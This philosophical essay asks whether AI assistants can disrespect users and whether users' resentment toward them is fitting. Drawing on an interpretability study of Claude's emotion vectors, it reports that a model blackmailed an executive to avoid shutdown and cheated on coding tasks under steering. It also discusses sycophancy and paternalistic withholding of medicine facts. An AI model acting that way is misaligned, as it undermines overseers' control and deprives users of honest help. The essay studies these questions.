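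None of the conditions mentions feeling, so a functional attitude could in principle meet them. The second condition is the hardest to establish for an assistant, because developers train assistants to give replies that people prefer. An assistant might defer to Joan only because people rate deference highly. But people often learn manners for similar reasons, and Björnsson and Hess point out that a commitment can begin strategically and later operate without any thought of advantage. Whether an assistant meets the second condition therefore depends on what drives its reply now, which is partly a matter of the model's internal activity.

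### Looking for emotions in Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from the April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said and thought.

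The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is its *emotion vector*, a direction they could measure or steer along. They also removed the main directions in which activity varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were probably unrelated to emotion.

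The vectors seem to track what a situation means as well as its wording. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great, had taken some Tylenol and wanted help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg but kept the user's cheerful wording, the "terrified" vector became more active.

To see whether the vectors affect what the model favours, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked it to choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

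They then steered half the activities while the model was reading about them and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that leads another by $d$ points is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a gain of 212 points would raise the chance of choosing the steered one from 50% to about 77%. A loss of 303 points would lower it to about 15%. The researchers tried 35 vectors, and the size of the effect correlated strongly (0.85) with each vector's original correlation with the scores. Simply disturbing the model wouldn't produce that pattern. But the steering was strong, at half the typical size of the model's activity, compared with a tenth or less in the study's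 other main steering experiments.

These results show that states resembling emotions can affect which activities the model favours, but regard is an attitude to a person. The list of 171 words includes "contemptuous", "disdainful", "scornful" and "indifferent", so a researcher could measure whether the vector for any of these words becomes more active when the model reads Joan's message. The researcher could then steer with the "contemptuous" vector only on the words that describe Joan, and test whether the model becomes more likely to withhold the rule.

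### Warmth and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how steering affected the assistant's treatment of users who said implausible things. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them when it shouldn't have. Steering away from these emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

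In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted future events and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the assistant asked how many paintings had not come true, and suggested painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. It also suggested talking to someone about the fear. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", it called the paintings a "gift" and recommended painting sunrises. When steered away from "loving", it suggested much the same test, more bluntly. When steered away from "calm", it swore, said the user was having a mental breakdown and ordered them in capitals to see a psychiatrist.

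The warmest of these replies is not the most respectful, because it gives the painter nothing to reason with, while even the blunt reply offers a way to check whether the belief is true. The order to see a psychiatrist is disrespectful in a different way, because it takes the decision away from the painter. So a scale from harshness to warmth can't also measure respect. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who disagrees honestly but warmly.

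The model's warmth may not be a response to anyone in particular. In another test, the "loving" vector became more active just before the assistant replied to each of eight messages, including one about a boring sales report and one about 3,000-year-old honey. Similarly, a nurse who calls every patient "darling" may be kind, but the word doesn't show that she has noticed a particular patient.

Training also seems to have made the assistant's representations less judgmental in at least one case. A user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because the assistant understood them better. After post-training, the model showed less activity along "smug" and more along "listless" and "sullen" than it had before. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as concern rather than judgment. Yet the post-trained model's reply included the phrase "warning signs I can't ignore", which some users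 would surely hear as a judgment.

Conversely, if contempt works like desperation, the assistant could treat Joan worse because of it while remaining perfectly polite. In coding tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered towards it, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text.

### Whether these states work like emotions

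Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. They also looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words, so when Claude writes a story, they reflect the characters' emotions.

In another attempt to find a lasting emotional state, the researchers trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or discussing something else. The probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form their methods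 missed. The model can also reconstruct an emotion from earlier parts of the conversation when needed.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique published in June, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that this falls short of functional emotion. They start from how emotions work in people and other animals, where they help to interpret a situation, by marking what is threatening or important, and reorganise the response to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour.

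Goldenberg and Gross think the model does some interpretation, since it responds to the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a concept than an emotion. They note that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and on different occasions, and that a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent region for each emotion.

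This part of the critique seems weaker than the rest. An emotion vector is a pattern spread across a network, so it doesn't conflict with the finding about brain regions. Since the study covered a single model, it couldn't have found differences between individuals. Variation between occasions is a better comparison, but an average over 1,200 stories would hide much of it.

The objection about reorganisation is more serious. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the emotion vectors affect the next word much as any other part of the context does, without narrowing attention or speeding anything up. In the blackmail experiment, set in a fictional company, an early version of the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. When the researchers steered it towards "desperate", the rate rose to 72%, and its reasoning became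 frantic and settled on threats as its only chance. That looks rather like narrowed attention, which would count against Goldenberg and Gross, but the researchers kept steering throughout, so the experiment can't show that the model would sustain such a state by itself.

Even if Goldenberg and Gross are right, disrespect might not require an emotion. The clerk who wants his lunch feels nothing in particular about Joan. Regard does require something to keep her standing from being overlooked when other aims compete with it, and in people emotions often do that. But Goldenberg and Gross accept that this doesn't require a body or even a single individual. They say that when a group faces a threat, its collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, although the fear is spread over many people.

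### Respect from a clock

Some philosophers think today's assistants are not the kind of thing that can be disrespectful. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that current chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. They see a threat to dignity in how people behave towards chatbots, and say that using them may violate the user's own self-respect.

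Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that present AI systems can neither respect nor disrespect anyone, because they aren't moral agents. On their account, respecting someone's autonomy means meeting a duty to them, and only moral agents, who are fit to be held responsible, can have duties. Laitinen and Sahlgren leave open whether future systems could be moral agents.

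Laitinen and Sahlgren still think we can hold machines to standards. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the time, though neither has a duty to. Philosophers call these standards *ought-to-be norms*. To find the norms for an AI system, Laitinen and Sahlgren ask what duties a moral agent would have in its place, and then require the system to function accordingly. So a system ought not to interfere with people's decisions about their own good, or "send a message" that they are incapable of making them. The actual duties belong to its designers, sellers and users, just as a clockmaker has a duty to make clocks that work.

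On this view, the assistant that sends Joan to the pharmacist may be defective, and she has a complaint against whoever made it or left it uncorrected. The approach is useful because she doesn't have to prove anything about the assistant's attitudes. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, 2024) similarly propose judging conversational agents by how they treat people, since the same words can be considerate in one situation and tactless in another.

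Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that a system can rely on statistics about groups without disrespecting people. They think it can treat someone as an individual if its information is detailed enough and relevant to the decision. By that standard, Joan's careless typing would be a poor basis for deciding what she may know about her own medicine.

Even if an assistant is not a moral agent, it may still be capable of disrespect. A six-year-old who sneers at a classmate's cheap shoes is being disrespectful, though we hold the child only partly responsible. Being responsible for disrespect therefore seems to require more than being disrespectful. Laitinen and Sahlgren could reply that the child already has some grasp of how the classmate deserves to be treated. That is a fair reply, but the question then becomes which capacities disrespect requires, and an assistant could have some of those without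 being a full moral agent.

### What companies can do without feeling

Companies are a useful comparison because many philosophers think companies have attitudes of their own, though few think they feel anything. Björnsson and Hess imagine Acme, an industrial chemical manufacturer committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Its board members vote according to what Acme's commitments imply, whatever they privately want. Acme could therefore abandon its concern for the environment even though every board member still cares about it.

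Björnsson and Hess argue from this that Acme has states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these states belong to Acme rather than its staff. Its actions can express something close to good or ill will, depending on its commitments. If its factory pollutes a river, Acme can accept responsibility, compensate the victims and change its methods because its position is that those who cause harm should do these things. They see no further function for a feeling to serve, and challenge sceptics to name one.

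They conclude that if arguments of this kind show that companies are agents, the same arguments also show that companies can have the equivalents of guilt and indignation. They admit that some readers will find this absurd and reject the starting point. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, for instance, argues that it is a mistake to treat companies as moral agents at all.

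In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List extends the comparison to machines. List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Companies and some AI systems can qualify, and List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Moral agency requires more, but List tentatively argues that both could achieve it under certain conditions.

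List points out that people are parts of a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and set it running. List thinks this can make AI systems more independent than companies. It could also weaken the comparison, because it may put AI systems at a disadvantage in having regard for people. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme could improve its conduct by hiring people who understand guilt and responsibility especially well. Those people presumably notice mistreatment partly because they can imagine how it feels, so Acme may manage without feelings of its own only because its staff have them.

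An assistant has nobody inside it to do this. But it has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who knew what it was like to be patronised, and that may be enough for it to recognise when Joan is being patronised. Researchers can test this by checking how well it does so in new situations. However, it can't correct itself lastingly, as Acme can. If Joan objects, the assistant may apologise and give her the rule, but unless its makers change something, the next person who types like her will probably get the original reply. So the assistant could meet the third condition for caring within a conversation, but only its makers could meet it across conversations.

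*Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere when the attitudes it expresses guide what it says or does. The same test applies to assistants. If an assistant refuses a request and says "I'd be worried about you", the remark would be sincere if a state that works like worry helped to produce the refusal. It would be insincere if a fixed rule produced the refusal and the model added the remark afterwards to soften it, even if nobody intended to deceive.

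### If only the makers have attitudes

Someone who rejects all this can say that only the makers have attitudes, so any disrespect must be theirs. This position is simpler, and it suits cases where the makers chose the behaviour. But it has two versions, because "the makers" can mean the individual employees or the company.

Suppose an analyst finds in the company's records that people who type like Joan get fewer direct answers about their medicines, and reports it. A manager notes that these customers rarely cancel, and the company spends its budget on something else. No employee thinks badly of Joan, and several would be upset to learn how she was treated. If only individuals can have attitudes, it is hard to find anyone who disrespected her, except perhaps the manager. But if Björnsson and Hess are right, the company itself disrespected her, because it recognised how it was treating her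 and gave this no weight.

If the company had not known about the pattern and had corrected it after finding out, the reply to Joan would have been a defect that did not come from disregard, even though she would have seen the same reply on her screen.

Separating the company from the assistant may also be artificial. At the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox discussed whether a group agent made up of both humans and AI could be blameworthy. If such groups exist, the company and its assistant might form one, in which the assistant responds to Joan herself and the staff provide the lasting self-correction. But List warns against holding something responsible merely because we would otherwise have too little responsibility to assign, as we do after a hurricane. The same caution applies to disrespect, since Joan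 may feel insulted when nobody has insulted her.

### The character and the network

If the assistant has a functional attitude towards Joan, that attitude could belong to the character or to the network that produces the character's words. In the emotion study, which bears on this question, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant or the user, and the results were much the same when they relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

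An active "contemptuous" vector wouldn't show that the network holds Joan in contempt, since the same vector would presumably be active while the network wrote dialogue for a snobbish duchess. In their summary of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the network to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head and whose behaviour changes as a result. They argue that being part of a character doesn't make the states unimportant, because the network uses the character to do its work.

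If a novelist writes a contemptuous letter in a character's voice, it insults nobody real while it stays in the novel. If the novelist posts it to a neighbour, the neighbour has received real contempt and can blame the novelist, who knew the letter would reach a real person and could have chosen not to send it. The assistant's replies are always like the posted letter, because they go to a real person and determine what she learns. But nothing in the study shows that the network has a viewpoint of its own from which it could decide whether to send them.

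This suggests that the judgment of Joan could belong to the network and the regard for her to the assistant. The network needs an estimate of her abilities to predict both what she will write and what the assistant will answer. Researchers could check this by having it write Joan's next message, as in the coin-flip experiment. If it makes her muddle the rule, it is using the low estimate even when it isn't writing the assistant's part. Regard is how much weight Joan's standing has in someone's treatment of her, and the network treats her in some way only by speaking to her as the assistant. So if anything disregards her, it is more plausibly the assistant than the network, provided that "the assistant" means the character as the network is now performing it, and not a description of the character on the company's website.

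Something in the network could still pick the character to serve a goal that no character has, a possibility Marks and colleagues raise. In that case, the assistant could have perfect regard for Joan while the network had none. The emotion study can't rule this out because it looked for emotions in the network's representations of characters and speakers.

### Indifference and the absence of a will

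The last possibility is that nothing in the system has any regard for Joan, good or bad. Although Strawson included indifference among the attitudes that people resent, a lack of regard doesn't seem to be enough to make the system disrespectful. A parking meter has no regard for Joan either, and it would be strange to call it disrespectful.

An agent is indifferent to Joan in the relevant sense only if it can take her standing into account but fails to give it weight. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company. The company had no wish to harm its passengers, but it was able to recognise dangers to them and change its procedures. If companies can have attitudes at all, this one was indifferent to its passengers' safety in a way the sea could not be, because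 the sea cannot recognise danger or act on it.

Treating the three conditions for caring as abilities helps to separate these cases. A system that lacks all three has no will towards Joan, while one that has them but doesn't use them in her case is functionally indifferent to her. Current assistants fall between the two. They can recognise that a decision belongs to the user and can revise a reply after an objection, but it is unclear whether they ever respond to the user's standing non-strategically.

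The vector for "indifferent" wouldn't help much here. It comes from stories about characters who shrug things off, so it should be active when the network writes about someone like that. Real indifference to Joan might involve no special activity. The facts about her standing would be available in the model and would affect its replies to other people, but not its reply to her.

A researcher could test for this by having two users ask about a missed tablet, Joan in her usual style and the other in careful English. Each would ask once plainly and once adding, "It's my decision, and I'd like the rule so I can make it." If adding that sentence gets the second user the rule but never gets it for Joan, the system can respond to a claim of authority but isn't responding to hers. The researcher would still have to rule out a filter that reacts to spelling. If the sentence makes no difference for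 either user, the system may have no regard to withhold from Joan, and her complaint is better addressed to the people who put it in charge of the answer.

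## Whether resentment at the assistant is fitting

Joan could only suspect that the assistant had disregarded her. Suppose another user, Nadia, is sure that it disregarded her. She asks why she can't find love in San Francisco, reads "First of all — you're not broken", and types back, "I never said I was, you smug piece of junk." Whether her anger is fitting, whether it does any good and whether it is understandable are separate questions.

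### Fitting, useful and understandable anger

An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so fear of a cobra is fitting when the snake is on a footpath but not when it is behind thick glass. If a zoo visitor jumps back from the glass, his fear is still understandable, and it might even be useful if it makes him more careful walking in snake country the next day.

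By the same standard, Nadia's resentment is fitting only if something with a will of some kind showed her ill will or indifference. Being useful doesn't make resentment fitting. If a friend bet her £100 that she couldn't stay angry until lunchtime, she would have a reason to stay angry, but the assistant would be no guiltier. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, adds that people don't necessarily stop feeling an emotion when they learn that it is unfitting.

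Not all anger is resentment. Tollon describes a phone that reports an error just as its owner is ordering running shoes at a special price. The owner's anger can be fitting if it is only about the frustrated goal, since the phone did frustrate it. "Agential anger", Tollon's term for resentment and indignation, also involves an urge to retaliate against an agent, and it makes no sense to take revenge on a phone. If the soothing lines wasted Nadia's time, she could be fittingly angry about that, but the dispute is about whether she could fittingly resent the assistant.

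### How often people swear at chatbots

In November 2026, the analytics company Searchable reported on how Americans talk to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The analysis covered 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the main results, which were that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory, or about one in 520. Many people therefore insult chatbots occasionally, but derogatory words make up very little of what they write.

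Surveys differ widely on how many people are rude to chatbots. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a Tidio survey in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Talker Research found that only 7% of 2,000 people described themselves as sometimes impolite to AI. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports a survey by the IT industry association Bitkom in which 6% of 1,005 people said they had insulted a bot. Some of the spread probably comes from the questions, since someone who has sworn at a chatbot once can truthfully say so and still describe themselves as generally polite. Searchable looked at what people had typed, which avoids relying on memory, but swear words alone don't show whether someone is cursing the chatbot or something else.

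The likely causes of users' hostility matter more here than the number of hostile messages. 葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the hostile messages in Searchable's data came after the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it refused on safety grounds or lectured the user. Most of this hostility looks like anger at a frustrated goal.

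The 8% doesn't show that people mind refusals and lectures less than mistakes, because it also depends on how often each occurs. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that 10 of every 100 replies contain a mistake and one contains a refusal or a lecture. Hostile messages per mistake would then be proportional to 52/10 = 5.2, and hostile messages per refusal or lecture to 8/1 = 8, so a refusal or lecture would be about one and a half times as likely as a mistake to provoke abuse.

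These figures cannot show that resentment is fitting. People also swear at printers and, like Alberts's shopper, at self-checkouts, but no one concludes that the machines bear them ill will. An emotion can also be fitting when hardly anyone feels it, as when a dishonest bank's customers haven't yet noticed what it did.

A follower of Strawson might object that how often people resent chatbots matters more than this. As Tollon explains, Strawson looked for the basis of responsibility in how people hold one another responsible, so if millions of people start resenting chatbots, perhaps the practice has grown to include them. But people who hold one another responsible do more than lash out. They also demand explanations, accept apologies, hold grudges and drop their resentment when they learn that the other party couldn't help it. Searchable's data show that people insult chatbots, but not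 whether they would defend their anger an hour later.

### Tom, Rachel and the robot

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho argues that resentment has no proper object when a machine is paternalistic. Ho imagines a society full of robots that act morally without supervision but have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self. Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain, has decided after careful thought to end his life. A robot stops him. In a second version, a passer-by named Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho assumes that both rescues are morally permissible and asks whether the robot's is still worse in some way.

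Ho thinks Tom's resentment is empty if a robot overrode his decision. Tom will naturally resent whoever did it, because he may feel that they showed him no respect. If it was a person, such as Rachel, his resentment responds to her will, but a robot has no goodwill, ill will or indifference for him to resent. Ho adds that the resentment can't give Tom the relief that anger sometimes brings, because he will realise that being angry at the robot is pointless.

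Ho finds the same frustration in the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, a robot can save only one of two drowning people. It calculates that Detective Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and a girl named Sarah has 11%, and it saves Spooner although he repeatedly asks it to save her. He distrusts robots from then on. Ho thinks this is reasonable, though it may seem ungrateful. A human rescuer could have apologised and said that she meant no disrespect, and Spooner could have forgiven her, but none of this is possible with the robot.

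Ho claims both that Tom's resentment at the robot is not fitting and that his anger has no outlet. Either claim could be true without the other. Anger with no proper object may still bring relief, as when someone kicks a flat tyre, and fitting anger may bring none. If Tom felt better after shouting at the robot, his resentment would be no more fitting, but Ho's case against robot paternalism would be weaker, because it relies partly on the second claim.

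### Whether humans have more reason to intervene

Ho also argues that Rachel had a reason to stop Tom that the robot lacked. Some reasons belong only to particular people. If seven-year-old James is dangerously overweight, his mother has a reason to make him lose weight that his doctor doesn't have, because she is his mother. Ho thinks that all humans capable of moral agency have a more general reason of this kind towards one another, and calls it *human-relative reason*.

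Ho starts from Strawson's participant stance, in which even strangers expect some goodwill from each other. Jane falls on the stairs and is in pain but not badly hurt. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks away. He presumably had no obligation to help, yet Jane can fairly resent his indifference. Her expectation of goodwill also gave him a reason to show concern. If he had offered to help and she had refused, Ho thinks he would still have had some reason to ask again.

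Robots without emotions aren't participants, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Ho concludes that, other things being equal, paternalism by a human is easier to justify than the same act by a robot. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and it may still be right to send a robot that is much better at rescuing people.

It isn't clear what the reason depends on. Suppose Rachel stops Tom only because a police cordon would make her miss her train. She is human, so she should have the reason. But Ho explains that her rescue is less awful than the robot's because she acts out of care, and in this case she doesn't. If the reason depends on care, some humans lack the reason, and a machine with something close to care might have it. If being human is enough, care doesn't explain why Tom should mind Rachel's rescue less.

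Tom might also prefer the robot, because only someone who can care about him can judge him unfit to decide. Turner similarly argued that a general law is easier to bear than the opinion of someone who knows us. Ho treats it as an advantage that Tom can meaningfully resent Rachel, but many people would rather have nothing to resent. So even if Ho is right that resentment of a machine is empty, the machine's intervention need not be harder to accept than Rachel's.

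### Blame from a machine

Ho makes a further argument, about machines that blame people, that is relevant to disapproving refusals. It relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to take their action as damaging one's relationship with them. In one example, Will and his wife Lizzy are arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury item. Kate, a stranger, tells Will that he should listen to his wife, and he replies that it is none of her business. Ho thinks Will is right, because the couple's argument doesn't affect his relationship with Kate. If the couple were shouting, Kate could blame them for that, because it shows disrespect to everyone nearby. A robot running an errand for its owner couldn't blame them, because it isn't a person they could disrespect. On this view, a machine that blames people is always meddling, though there may sometimes be enough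 reason to allow it.

Telling Nadia "You're not broken" doesn't blame her for anything, so this argument doesn't apply to it. It applies better to the refusals that Li and colleagues studied, most of which appealed to ethics. But unlike Will, someone who asks an assistant for help with a harmful plan has asked it to take part, and anyone asked for help can say why they won't give it. Ho's objection is more convincing when the assistant criticises the user's character or choices after dealing with the request.

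### Assistants that express care

Ho stipulates that the robots have no emotions, and accepts that the argument wouldn't apply to robots that were persons. Current assistants don't fit the stipulation neatly, because they constantly express care and some of them have functional attitudes.

Suppose the robot tells Tom, "I care about you too much to let you do this." If no state in the robot corresponds to those words, Ho's point becomes stronger. Unlike a silent barrier, the words mislead Tom by encouraging him to respond as he would to Rachel, and when he does, his resentment still has no object.

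If a state that works like care caused the rescue, Ho can no longer assume that the robot has no will. Ho could reply that a will requires felt emotion. Ho seems to hold this view, saying that dogs have qualities of will because they have emotions, even though they arguably aren't persons. But Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can care, or fail to care, without feeling anything. Anyone who accepts their argument needs another reason to exclude an assistant, such as its inability to make lasting corrections to itself.

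The claim that robots aren't participants *by default* is more defensible. Ho accepts that people can choose to treat a robot as a companion, and compares this to adopting a child, where the special reasons begin only after the choice. But Ho goes too far in adding that an owner who has made this choice is willing to accept the robot's interference, so it isn't paternalism. Choosing a companion doesn't mean accepting all of its interference, just as a woman who marries hasn't agreed to let her husband hide her car keys.

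Nadia hasn't even made the choice. She opened a program to ask a question, and its makers had given it the manner of a friend. On Ho's view, the assistant therefore had no special reason to comfort her, whatever its internal states. That is a good criticism of the reply, but it doesn't show that resentment is fitting, because a person can overstep through clumsiness, without ill will or indifference.

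### Character, judgment and regard

Tollon argues that people should take Strawson's objective stance towards existing AI systems. On this view, the systems are exempt from responsibility because of what they are, like small children, so people don't need to find an excuse for each thing they do. Tollon tests this against three kinds of responsibility that the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished. The distinction matters because a system could be exempt from one kind and not from another. For example, most people think it pointless to demand remorse from a psychopath but still feel contempt for what he does.

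*Attributability* concerns character. We disdain people for faults that reflect what they care about, so it wouldn't be fitting to disdain a considerate partner who snaps once during a stressful month at work. Tollon holds that AI systems care about nothing and that any values they seem to have come from their makers. But getting values from others doesn't show that they aren't one's own, since Nadia got many of hers from her parents. It is harder to tell whether assistants care about anything. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's behaviour can show its quality of will, and that the system can be blameworthy for it.

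If they are right, a fixed preference for soothing people over answering them might be a fault in the assistant itself. "You're not broken" was characteristic of GPT-5.2 Instant, as the memes showed. But a stock phrase may be only a verbal habit, like saying "no worries" to everyone, which is weak evidence of what anyone cares about. Better evidence would be the assistant repeatedly choosing comfort even when users said this was keeping them from the information they wanted.

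*Answerability* concerns whether someone can justify their judgments. Tollon thinks that an AI system can at most explain how it reached an output, not give reasons that make the output appropriate. Tollon also considers Daniel Tigard's more modest "technological answerability", which requires only that a system recognise a demand for an answer and respond usefully, as when Netflix tells a viewer why it recommended a show.

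Tollon wrote before ChatGPT existed. Nadia can now ask the assistant why it assumed that she felt broken, and it will give her fluent reasons and probably an apology. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with why it produced the original sentence. Chen and colleagues' probes suggested that a model's reports of its own impressions aren't reliable. Tollon worried that companies might use psychologically satisfying answers to gloss over ethical faults in their systems. An assistant's well-worded apology could obscure those faults even if no one intended it to.

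*Accountability* is the kind of responsibility that goes with resentment. It requires regard, which Tollon defines as the ability to weigh other people's interests and take them into account. The target must also be able to understand a complaint and appreciate that it did something wrong. Tollon thinks current systems can do neither, and that their not being conscious yet is enough to rule out accountability.

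The claim about weighing interests is now the easiest to dispute. Assistants change their replies when users explain what is at stake for them, but whether this shows any regard for the users depends, as it did with Joan, on what produces the replies. The claim about consciousness will persuade only people who think taking someone's perspective requires consciousness.

Shoemaker's distinctions also allow a mixed verdict that Tollon rejects. Nadia could find the assistant smug, as readers find a narrator smug, and stop using it without believing that it wronged her. Such disdain requires less of its object than resentment does. It seems the more defensible reaction to an assistant that has a stable manner but whose regard for anyone is in doubt.

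### What blame can achieve

Even if Nadia's anger isn't fitting, it might do some good. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, which they treat as a separate question from whether the systems can be blameworthy. They consider only systems that meet List's minimal definition of an agent. Toddlers and many animals also meet that definition, so meeting it doesn't show that an agent deserves blame.

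Their argument has two premises. The first is that blame does several valuable things for us. The second is that if blame would still do enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, we have some reason to extend it to that target, though other reasons may outweigh it. They don't count retribution among the valuable functions, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm current AI systems, which plausibly have no painful experiences and no obvious desire to escape criticism. Their case relies instead on benefits such as changing how the target behaves in future.

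Nadia's message could change the assistant's behaviour for the rest of the conversation, since the model reads it before writing its next reply. It is less clear that she needed to be rude. According to 24 Канал, 31% of complaints with swearing in Searchable's data were resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm corrections. The problem remained unfixed in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones. People may swear more at problems that are harder to fix, so the swearing may not have caused the difference.

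These figures also don't measure blame, because a calm correction can express it. Altehenger and Menges count even quietly unfriending someone on social media as blame. They also count unexpressed resentment, which can't affect an assistant. A colleague might tell from Nadia's face or a long silence that she was annoyed, but the assistant has only her text.

After the conversation ends, her message changes nothing in the model unless its makers act on it. The complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant do seem to have had an effect, since OpenAI promised fewer such phrases in the next model. But if blame had this effect, it did so by influencing people, and a polite bug report might have done the same. A defender of blame could answer that hardly anyone files a bug report about tone, and that it took irritation to make people write on Reddit and cancel their subscriptions.

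The argument is also less pressing for a reply like Nadia's. Altehenger and Menges start with systems that make high-stakes decisions with little human control, such as driverless cars and medical devices, and say that smarter vending machines wouldn't raise the same challenge. An unwanted line of comfort is closer to the vending machine, though an assistant that kept withholding facts about medicines would be closer to the medical device.

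Expressing anger has drawbacks too. In November 2026, Anthropic began to prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The rule probably wouldn't cover a single outburst like Nadia's, since it is hardly sustained. 葉 reports that Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, welcomed the rule partly because contempt for chatbots might spread to how people treat each other. That would be a good reason for Nadia not to express her anger, but it doesn't affect whether the assistant wronged her.

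### The user's own dignity

Van der Rijt and colleagues' worry about the user's self-respect is a different reason not to treat a chatbot as someone who can wrong us. They start from the idea that respect between persons is mutual, in that each of us has the authority to make demands of others and recognises the same authority in them. People who treat a chatbot as a partner in this relationship give it recognition that it can't return.

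The argument mainly concerns respectful behaviour, but it seems to extend to resentment. Resenting someone means demanding that they acknowledge what they did, which treats them as able to answer. If Nadia waits for the assistant to admit that it was wrong about her, she is asking for recognition from something that can't give it. On this view, her resentment would be slightly demeaning to her as well as unfitting.

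Her outburst probably doesn't treat the self-checkout as an authority or an equal, since she calls it a "piece of junk." The argument applies better to a user who spends an hour trying to make the assistant understand how hurtful it was.

Resentment can also express self-respect. People who never mind being talked down to may have too low an opinion of themselves, and Nadia's anger shows that she doesn't accept being described as fragile. A defender of the argument can grant this and say that she should stand up for herself to someone who can listen. That seems right, but it makes her anger misdirected rather than undignified. And if companies replace their staff with chatbots that talk like people, the companies are responsible for much of the indignity, not the user.

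### Resentment that reaches the makers

Ho thinks that Tom should resent the people who deployed the robot. One might object that the robot is then only a surrogate that conveys their care for Tom, so there is no robot paternalism to worry about. Ho answers with the example of a father who buys the best available robot to raise his daughter. The robot behaves lovingly, but she can reasonably conclude that her father doesn't love her enough, because he could have spent the time with her himself. So what people express through a machine can differ from what the machine appears to express. In Nadia's case, the assistant's warmth isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI cared about her.

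If Nadia resents the makers instead of the assistant, she has to resent them for something different. She can't fittingly resent OpenAI for thinking that *she* felt broken, since nobody there thought about her. She could resent it for selling a product that treated people who ask about loneliness as fragile, or for failing to fix it after complaints. This is a smaller grievance, which she shares with many other users, and it depends on facts about the company, such as what its staff knew and how quickly they acted.

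### Verdicts on the San Francisco reply

The positions agree about Nadia's reply more than their arguments would suggest.

| Position | Is her resentment at the assistant fitting? | What she could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | No, if the assistant has no emotions and so no will | Resent the makers, if they showed users too little regard |
| Tollon | No, because the assistant is exempt | Be annoyed about the wasted time and treat the phrase as a fault |
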